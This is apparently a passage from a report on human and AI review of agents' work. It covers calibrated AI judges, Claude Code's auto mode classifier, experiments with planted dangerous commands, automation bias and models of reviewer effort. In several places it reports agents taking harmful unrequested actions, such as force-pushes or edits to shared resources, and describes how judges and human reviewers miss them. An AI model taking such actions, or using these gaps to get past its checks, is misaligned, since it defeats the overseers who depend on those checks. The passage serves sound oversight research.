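Their solution has two stages. The judge first ranks the candidates, and they use the calibration set to measure how far down the ranking people's favourite tends to be. If the favourite is in the top three often enough, the judge keeps the top three from each new set. In the second stage, the judge picks a winner only if that candidate leads the runner-up by at least a threshold, which is set the same way as in *Trust or Escalate*. In both stages, a stricter threshold reduced agreement in at most 8% of comparisons.

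If the shortlist contains the favourite 95% of the time and the final choice from it is right 95% of the time, the combined guarantee is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. This requires the extra assumption that the favourite is no more likely to be missing from the shortlist when the judge is confident. Li and colleagues support the assumption with data but don't prove it.

When the judge abstains, a person can compare three patches instead of twenty. But all twenty may be bad, so accepting the best one requires a separate decision.

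A person may also need to look at only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI model scored all ten, and a formula chose a few for human review. In its simplest form, the value of asking a person about an aspect is

(effect on the final score)² × variation in human opinion that the AI's scores don't predict.

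This resembles the cost rule, but uses the effect on the final score instead of the loss, and the unpredicted variation instead of the chance of error. A large difference between the AI's scores and people's doesn't by itself give an aspect priority. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high, the team can subtract two points without asking anyone. A person has much more to add on originality if the AI gives every paper the same score for it.

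Tan and colleagues tested the formula on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, with GPT-5-mini as the AI. When combined with the AI's scores, human views on three aspects of a paper predicted the average reviewer score about as well as human views on all ten. The three aspects were originality, significance and whether the evidence supported the claims. The formula chose the same three for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have worked just as well. On its own, GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 96% of the papers the conference had rejected.

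No reviewer took part in the test. A model extracted the human opinions from old reviews, which also contained the scores the method was meant to predict. When the researchers used one reviewer's opinions to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the benefit of all ten. Tan and colleagues don't claim to have saved reviewers any time, because a reviewer who comments on three aspects still has to read the paper.

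Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, and the formula never selected it. Tan and colleagues recommend that a person always review rare but important matters, such as ethics, safety and legal compliance, and fully review a random sample of cases. The online shop's owner could similarly check the refund policy in every relevant change and leave code style to the judge.

### Claude Code's auto mode

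Claude Code's auto mode chooses which of an agent's actions reach a person. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283. An action passes through up to four steps:

1. An allowlist lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead. Users can add narrow exceptions, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the judge.
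2. A fast filter allows or blocks each remaining action without reasoning about it.
3. If the filter blocks an action, the model considers the same material again and reasons about it before reaching a verdict.
4. If the second stage also blocks the action, the worker receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the worker stops and the case goes to the person. If the session is running without anyone to ask, it ends.

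A project's settings files can't turn on auto mode, so someone else's code can't loosen the checks on the agent that works on it.

The reasoning stage cuts false rejects from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises false accepts from 6.6% to 17%. It can release actions that the filter blocked, but it can't lower the false accept rate because it never reviews the actions that the filter allowed.

Suppose 10,000 actions reach the filter and 50 (an invented figure) are harmful. The table shows average results at Anthropic's error rates, so some entries are fractions. The last column shows the minimum damage per harmful action that would justify a $20 review, if the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions.

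| Outcome | Actions | Harmful | Damage above which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter allows | 9,108 | 3.3 | $69,000 |
| Filter blocks, reasoning stage releases | 811 | 5.2 | $3,900 |
| Both stages block | 81 | 41.5 | Already blocked |

The filter alone would block 892 actions, only about one in twenty of them harmful. Adding the second stage cuts the number blocked to 81, about half of them harmful, but raises the number of harmful actions let through from 3.3 to 8.5. Because Anthropic had only 52 cases of overstepping, that last figure could plausibly be from about 5 to 15.

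The reasoning stage also keeps the limit of twenty blocks useful. At the filter's false reject rate, a session of entirely harmless work would reach the limit after about 235 actions on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

The 811 actions on which the two stages disagree are the best candidates for extra human review. Each has only a 0.6% chance of being harmful, so reviewing them pays only if a harmful action costs more than $3,900. A harmful action is unlikely to cost that much on a developer's private copy of a project, but it easily could on a live customer database. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The $3,900 threshold also depends on how careful the reviewer is. If people caught only 14% of harmful commands, as testers did in an Anthropic experiment described by the developer blog Hyrax, the threshold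 would rise to about $23,000.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Approval of one action also doesn't extend to every similar action afterwards. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the judge's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

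The limits of three and twenty blocks don't help with these misses, because an action the judge allows doesn't count towards either limit. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's.

### Routing by confidence and by stakes

A judge that wrongly concludes it has permission may be confident, so sending only its uncertain verdicts to a person would miss many of these cases. A fixed rule requiring the user's approval for every force-push would catch them regardless of the judge's verdict.

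The cost rule explains when each approach works. Routing by confidence uses only the chance of error, while routing by stakes uses only the loss an error would cause. Suppose four changes to the online shop are waiting, and the owner has time to review two of them and catches 80% of errors. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Chance of error | Loss | Expected damage that review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
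| Internal stock report | 20% | $100 | $16 |
| Wording of a help page | 10% | $50 | $4 |
| Library upgrade | 3% | $1,000 | $24 |
| Refund calculation | 1% | $20,000 | $160 |

Routing by confidence would send the stock report and the help page to a person and prevent $20 of expected damage. Routing by stakes would send the refund calculation and the library upgrade instead and prevent $184. Routing by stakes works better here because the losses vary far more than the chances of error. If every change could do about the same damage, the owner should start with the least certain ones.

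Mistakes that can be reversed cause smaller losses. If the shop held every refund for a day before paying it, the owner could correct a wrong calculation before most of the money left. If the delay cut the loss from $20,000 to $500, reviewing the change would prevent only $4 of expected damage. The delay could be a better investment than another reviewer, although customers would have to wait for their money.

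Routing by stakes can send a corrected spelling mistake to a person just because it was in a payment file. The worker can also misjudge the stakes. Anthropic describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or assume that someone else's branch is their own. The routing rule should therefore depend on facts that the worker can't get wrong, such as the address of the database, rather than on the worker's description of the action.

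A sensible approach is to send expensive, irreversible actions to a person however confident the judge is, and to use the judge's calibrated confidence to decide which other actions a person reviews. The judge can still reject obviously bad requests before they reach the person.

### Clearing legal answers

Answers to questions about contracts suit routing by confidence because a team can check many similar answers in one batch. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) describe a judge built by Amazon Web Services and the legal AI company Robin AI. The judge splits each answer into claims, marks each claim as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important information the answer left out. It then scores the answer for correctness and relevance, and the relevance score also accounts for omissions.

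An answer could skip human review if its correctness score was perfect and its relevance score was at least 0.80. On the company's own data, 270 of 870 answers qualified. Lawyers gave these an average correctness score of about 0.99 out of 1. The relevance threshold was 0.85 for a public set of contract questions, where 51 of 150 answers qualified and their average score was 0.96.

More than 90% of the answers were typically fully correct before any triage, so clearing a third of them at random might have produced similar scores. An average of 0.96 means that at least about 4% of the cleared answers contained some error. If each error cost $1,000, the 2.5% threshold would still send all of these answers to a lawyer.

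Enguehard and colleagues report time savings of up to 50%, but that figure is for the contract type with the largest saving. Across all nine types, their estimates total a drop from 107 hours to about 74, or 31%. Nobody worked under the new system. The estimates assume that the answers left for people take no longer to review than the ones the judge clears. They probably take longer, since the judge clears the least contentious answers.

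### Varying the amount of review in breast screening

The best evidence that triage can save expert time without obvious harm comes from medicine. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI support in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

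The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to standard double reading. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the researchers found no sign that detection had fallen in the results for the first 80,033 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the full trial, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading work by 44%.

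A screening system can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones, so the final analysis counted interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

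The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the new system narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The evidence is better for the improvement in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detected, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%.

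At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared one on its own, and its coverage, in the terms used for AI judges, was zero. The trial therefore supports using an AI score to decide how much human review a case gets, but not removing human review from low-risk cases. It also can't separate the benefit of the triage from that of the AI's marks on the images.

The scores also missed many interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in a separate cohort, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 94% and left the second almost unchanged. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of more than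 half the women with interval cancers, though some of those cancers may not have been visible yet.

A software team could copy the design by having one person read every change to its payment system and a second person read the changes the AI judge scores as riskiest. This saves less time than merging the low-risk changes unread, but one person would still read any bad change that the judge scored as low-risk.

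## Preparing people to review well

The online shop's calculations were based on a reviewer catching 80% of bad changes, which may be optimistic. In recent experiments with AI agents, people often caught no more than half of the bad work, and many were confident about work whose faults they had missed.

### People and a classifier reviewing the same commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. As they worked, they answered the permission prompts an agent shows before it runs a command. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also had auto mode's classifier judge the same commands.

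The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Some of the commands that got past the classifier probably looked less dangerous to people too.

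Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two human rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, although tiredness or habit seems a more natural explanation.

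People might do better in their own work than the testers did, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may not have known which files mattered. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was testing its own product, and announced the result together with its decision to make auto mode the default. It didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the study.

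Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He also points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions. He worries, for example, about a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a program that steals the user's data. A person would probably approve that command too, because it looks like an ordinary part of the work.

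Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and the comparison covered only flagged sessions. People who choose manual approval may also do riskier work.

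All of this concerns people who interrupt other work to approve single commands. An engineer who sets aside time to read a finished change may do better.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are inattentive. If one command in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of commands, compared with 39% of plans, and Anthropic suggests that this is because many approve commands by reflex. That may be true, but the planted commands are much better evidence of inattention because the testers should have rejected every one.

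Plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and file comparisons are the most informative approval requests, while most requests show a raw command on a single line. People may not be able to tell from the command what it will do. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Even a person who reads such a request with full attention can't make an informed decision. The study counted uninformative requests as a factor in 31 of 290 reports about agents and users' files.

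A developer may reject a reasonable plan because reading it made her realise that she wants something different. Rejecting it is then a way of editing her request. Developers rarely have a similar reason to reject a command.

The 3% also leaves out commands that nobody was asked to approve. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or turned off permission requests for shell commands. People who find the requests pointless are probably the most likely to turn them off.

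A team could test the attention explanation by planting equally serious and visible faults in plans and commands. If people caught far more of the faults in plans, that would be a reason to have them spend more of their time reviewing plans. Until someone runs that test, the gap is mainly a reason to show reviewers more information.

### Reviewing the record of what an agent did

More information can also overwhelm a reviewer. An agent's trace records its plan and actions, and often includes screenshots of what it saw. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study involved twelve employees of a large technology company.

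In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. Participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive.

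The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a cited summary that linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

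People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because each step can be sensible even if the agent carried it out badly.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to highlighted passages in the trace. Each person reviewed four answers with it and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new interface.

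That small gain came from people rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new interface. The average confidence scores imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. When they missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the old one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this confidence. They wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement received a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. With only twelve participants, the study can't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy, but its result is a good reason not to judge a review interface by how fast or confident it makes people.

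### Testing without exposing the defect

A code reviewer can check the agent's account by running the program. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

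People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They did more than the compulsory checks in 65 cases, so most of the failures did not come from a lack of activity. But they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases. They misread that evidence in five cases, and in four others they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error, but testing an approved charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Some people asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Such a request looks like verification in a log, but the agent's check may not test anything relevant.

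In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, people rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time probably went into repairing it.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They added their own checks about as often as before, but more of those checks tested the right thing. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group that didn't see its results.

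Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. People who often used AI agents did no better than others. A team should therefore choose reviewers who could do the work themselves.

The 39% average depends on which defects the researchers chose, as success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. At a 39% success rate, the online shop's threshold for review would rise from a 2.5% chance of error to about 5%.

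### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish it from complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it usually works, and from anchoring, in which they agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. All three can affect someone who opens a change and finds that an AI judge has already approved it.

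When errors are rare, reviewers tend to become complacent, because someone who approves everything is nearly always right and finishes sooner. She may go weeks without any sign that her reviews matter, and she gets little practice at recognising when she should step in. Mitchell and colleagues trace this problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which she argued that automation erodes the skills operators need when it fails.

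Dissanayake and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the agent's code visibly failed the supplied checks, and in 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. This suggests that a single success can restore people's trust, but those 11 cases came from only six people. Neither this experiment nor Anthropic's varied how often bad work appeared, so neither can separate the effect of rarity from that of tiredness or habit.

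*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects over several months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over the period.

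The data are compatible with habituation, which Yu and colleagues think is the best explanation, but don't establish it. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That argument isn't convincing, because the agents received updates during the study and the researchers had no measure of how good their code was. If the code improved, reviewers would have had less to comment on, so approvals would have risen and comments fallen even if they read every line.

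*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment in another field, in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions" on 199 people as a way to reduce automation bias. These functions make people think at the moment of decision, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. They reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, whereas explanations of the AI's answer didn't reduce it. People liked the most effective versions least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

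The same work describes a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2024) of pathologists' decisions, in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe but no more frequent. A team that asks reviewers to think harder while keeping an impossible deadline may therefore gain little on the cases that matter most.

### A procedure for human review

These findings suggest a procedure in which people make fewer decisions, see the evidence they need, and form their own view before they see the judge's. Researchers have tested parts of it, mostly in other settings, but nobody has tested all of it together.

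A team can begin by grouping small approvals into larger ones. Suppose an engineer catches 60% of bad changes when she reviews 20 in a session, but only 15% when she reviews 100. If the 20 riskiest changes include five bad ones and all 100 include eight, she catches an average of three in the short session and 1.2 in the long one. These numbers are invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also finds, using a model of a reviewer who tires, that sending her more actions beyond some point makes the system less safe.

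No experiment has compared many small decisions with a few large ones at the same total workload. When one decision covers a long list of steps, a reviewer can miss a harmful step among the harmless ones. Steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting customer records, should therefore still require separate approval.

Each decision then needs a review packet, a short document that puts the original request beside the evidence. The table gives an invented example for a change to the online shop's refunds.

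| Part of the packet | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release automatic refunds today, or return the change to the worker |
| Original request | "Customers who cancel before the parcel leaves should get back what they paid" |
| What changed | The refund amount now comes from the order record |
| Assumptions | Delivery charges count as part of what the customer paid |
| Evidence | Links to the test orders and the refunds they produced |
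| Not tested | Orders paid partly with a gift card |
| Reviewer's verdict and decisive test | Blank until the reviewer fills it in |
| Judge's verdict | Hidden until the reviewer has recorded hers |

The assumptions are worth listing because people often can't find them on their own. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether AI monitors can identify important choices an agent made without telling the user, and cite the evidence for each. A worker that lists its own assumptions may leave out those it never noticed making, so the judge or a monitor should add to the list.

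Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study gives some support for listing requirements and assumptions, but in their third, people caught no more errors. The packet should therefore link each requirement to evidence and leave out green ticks. It should also distinguish requirements that the work fails from those for which nobody found evidence.

Reviewers are probably better off without live video of the agent at work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that use websites. It found that a common layout, which shows the agent's written plan beside its live actions, divided people's attention, narrowing what they noticed and increasing their mental load.

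The reviewer should record her own verdict before she sees the judge's. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment supports this idea in general, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for AI agents, but neither tested it on agents' code. Even a mild recommendation might influence people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used permission prompts that described each action without recommending approval. Hiding the judge's verdict slows the review, since the reviewer may spend ten minutes finding a fault that the judge has already described. It makes most sense when a mistake would be serious.

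Before approving, she should also name a decisive test, one that would fail if the change had the fault she fears most. For the refund change, she could place an order with a discount code, cancel it and check that the refund equals the discounted price. If the change wrongly refunds the full list price, this test would fail, but the same test without a discount would pass. She can run the test herself or ask for the result, but she should write down the expected amount first.

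Reviewers are asked for a decisive test because people in *Looks Fine to Me* often ran tests that could not have revealed the defect. Nobody has measured whether asking for one helps. Reviewers might respond with stock phrases, so someone should read a sample of their answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends questions that require a specific claim, such as which denied request shows that an access restriction still works, because reviewers can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by just ticking a box.

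Sessions should have a limit, but no experiment has established what it should be. The drop from 17% to 5% after 50 permission prompts doesn't show how many code changes a reviewer can read safely. A sensible start is to stop after an hour, or after a fixed number of decisions, and lower the limit if reviewers catch fewer errors late in a session. Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating people between tasks and having them practice regularly without AI. Both are plausible ways to preserve skill, but the paper doesn't test them.

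Planted errors can measure a reviewer's false accept rate in the same way as a judge's. They also keep bad work common enough that reviewers expect it. Reviewers should find out soon afterwards what they missed and which test would have exposed it. *Looks Fine to Me* found improvement after feedback, which is encouraging, but alertness fades quickly after a visible failure, so planting one error every few months would probably do little.

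Individual reviewers' catch rates are too uncertain to use for ranking. Someone who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data for performance reviews. They suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a rotation or more training.

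A team can test a new review procedure by randomly assigning half of the planted errors to it and half to the old one, then comparing the share of errors that people catch under each. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, the team would need nearly 100 planted errors under each procedure. The team should also record how long the reviews take and how many good changes people reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

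## Budgeting human time as tasks get harder

A reviewer who runs a decisive test on every change reviews fewer changes in a day. Harder tasks reduce that number further, and how much depends on what makes them hard.

### Length, novelty and the cost of checking

Long tasks usually involve many decisions, but some are still easy to describe and check. For example, renaming a field in 400 of the online shop's files takes one sentence to describe, and building the code shows whether it worked.

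In a novel task, the agent can't infer what the person wants. If a shop owner asks for a "less annoying" returns page, she might mean a shorter form, faster refunds or free postage. The change may take only a few lines of code, but somebody first has to ask her which she means.

A task can also take a long time to check. A new rule for spotting fraudulent orders might be short and precisely specified, but nobody will know how well it works until the shop has used it for months.

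Novel tasks take up human time before the work starts, or when the agent stops to ask a question. Tasks that are slow to check take it up at the end. Length matters most when a longer task also brings more novelty and more slow checking. AI companies often measure difficulty by how long a person would need for the task, which doesn't separate these three factors.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code were among the first AI products people adopted because a person can check their output in seconds. They expect more computing power to keep making work cheaper to automate, while the need for human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. Agents would then do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

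This argument is theoretical, and the time needed for checking can change. A good set of tests can replace an hour of reading with a minute of computing. Catalini and colleagues advise companies to invest in tools for observing agents and in reliable reference data. They are more sceptical of using AI to verify AI, because shared blind spots can create false confidence.

### Liang's model of human effort

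Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how human effort grows with the size of a task. If a task consists of E decisions, the effort is

H = (novelty + verification + correction + decomposition) × E.

Novelty is the share of decisions on which the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify them. The other terms are the average effort per decision spent checking the output, fixing errors and splitting the task into pieces an agent can handle. One unit is the effort of specifying one decision.

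In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel. Specifying them takes an average of 0.30 units of human effort per decision, checking takes 0.05 and correcting errors takes 0.49, for a total of 0.84. The simulation leaves out decomposition. A task with 1,000 decisions takes 840 units, and one with 2,000 takes 1,680.

The linear growth is largely an assumption. Each term is a constant multiplied by E, so their total is too, a step Liang calls "essentially bookkeeping". Growth is also linear in the simulations, but only because they use the same assumptions. Whether it is linear for real tasks depends on whether the constants stay the same as those tasks get longer. Liang lists five assumptions and considers how each could fail.

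| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision needs its own instruction | One general instruction settles many decisions | Could grow more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The agent guesses some novel decisions correctly | Still grows linearly, but from a lower level |
| Checking means inspecting some fraction of the output | Tests or formal proofs check it automatically | Checking could take the same effort at any length |
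| People know what they want before the work starts | They find out by reacting to what they see | Grows at least linearly |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | It learns what the person wants as it goes along | Specification could grow only logarithmically |

The first assumption looks doubtful for much software work. The single instruction "Customers can cancel until the parcel leaves the warehouse" determines what the cancel button, the refund email and the stock count should each do. Liang accepts that such instructions save effort, possibly a lot, but expects growth to stay close to linear in practice.

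The assumption about checking can also fail without automation. Suppose an agent sorts a shop's products into categories, and the owner only needs to know that fewer than 1% are wrong. By the rule of three, checking 300 at random and finding no errors gives her about 95% confidence, whether the shop has 3,000 products or 300,000, so her effort doesn't grow with the task. Sampling is much less useful when a single error is serious, since 1% of 300,000 is still 3,000 mistakes.

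Liang thinks learning during the task is the most likely reason the model would fail, but points out that current agents don't update their underlying model as they work. They can still refer to earlier answers. Once the owner has said that refunds include delivery charges, a worker with that answer in its notes shouldn't need to ask again.

The model predicts that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or, if the agent can handle everything, doesn't grow at all. This prediction, which Liang calls the one most likely to be wrong, also assumes that the model's terms stay constant. If later decisions increasingly repeat earlier ones, the share of novel decisions falls as the task gets longer, and effort grows more slowly than the task.

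The evidence offered for the model doesn't test it. Liang cites a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI tools made 16 experienced developers 19% slower across 246 tasks. Liang attributes the slowdown to the tasks being novel to the AI, but nobody measured their novelty. The model would also fit a speedup if the tasks were assumed to be routine. A proper test would record the human minutes spent on tasks of different lengths but similar novelty.

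The model is more useful for showing where human time goes. In the simulations, a much more capable agent cuts human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, of which 0.30 units is specification. Specification remains that high because Liang kept the share of novel decisions at 30%. A better agent might also be better at inferring what people want, and if the novel share fell to 10%, the same calculation would give about 0.14 units. In a separate calculation with 30% novelty, making the output fully checkable by machine cuts effort from 0.37 to 0.08 units, because the agent can then correct many of its own mistakes. All the inputs are invented, but the results suggest that clearer requests and better tests can save as much human time as a better agent.

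### How often to check a long task

Liang also gives a formula for how often a person should check an agent's work. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k steps in a row all succeed with probability pᵏ. For this to stay at or above a target R, the person has to check at least every

k = log R / log p

steps, rounded down. The table uses a target of 80%.

| Steps that succeed | Steps between checks | Checks in a 10,000-step task |
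|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 22 | 455 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 45 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 5 |

When errors are rare, log p is close to minus the error rate, so the formula gives a k of about 0.22 divided by the error rate. Making errors ten times rarer therefore makes checks about ten times rarer. This doesn't support Liang's conclusion that the frequency of checks falls "only logarithmically with capability" as agents improve.

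Liang expects slow progress because each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly the same engineering effort. If so, that same effort cuts the number of checks by a factor of ten each time, which is very fast. A given agent still needs twice as many checks on a task twice as long. If tasks grow tenfold in length each time errors become ten times rarer, the number of checks stays about the same.

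Checking less often saves a reviewer reading time if she can check the result directly, for example by placing a few test orders in the shop. If she instead reads everything the agent has done since the last check, she reads all 10,000 steps however often she stops, and longer intervals only reduce interruptions.

An 80% target also means that up to one stretch of work in five contains an error. If the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, about 4% of stretches still contain one, and five stretches have an 18% chance of containing at least one. For an agent that gets 99% of steps right, a 95% target would cut the interval from 22 steps to 5.

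Real errors aren't spread evenly, so a reviewer will usually do better to check after a risky step, such as a change to the structure of the customer database, than after exactly 22 steps. The agent can work for longer between checks when the edits are routine.

### The double burden of hard tasks

On hard tasks, the worker produces more bad work, and the judge may also miss a larger share of it. The table shows both effects for 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard outputs. All the rates are invented, and the judge rejects 10% of good outputs in both columns.

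| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs before review | 800 | 200 |
| False accept rate | 10% | 30% |
| Good outputs accepted | 720 | 180 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 20 | 240 |
| Pass precision | 97% | 43% |

Pass precision fell mostly because the worker did worse on hard tasks. It would still have fallen to 69% if the judge had kept its 10% false accept rate on those tasks, but only to 92% if the judge alone had become worse.

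The effect on human time is larger still. Suppose a person reads every accepted output, spending 5 minutes on an easy one and 30 on a hard one. She spends about 5 minutes for each good easy output she finds and 70 for each good hard one. Finding a good hard output therefore takes her nearly fourteen times as long, even though a single hard review takes only six times as long.

The team could reduce the 70 minutes by improving either the worker or the judge. Doubling the worker's success rate on hard tasks to 40% would bring it down to 45 minutes, and cutting the judge's false accept rate from 30% to 10% would bring it down to 43.

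The patch judge that Iyengar tested was more lenient on easy tasks, so judges don't necessarily miss more bad work on hard ones. A team should therefore measure its judge's error rates separately for easy and hard tasks, sorting them by the kinds of difficulty that matter in its own queue.

### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's researchers have to help their coding agents. Over a six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

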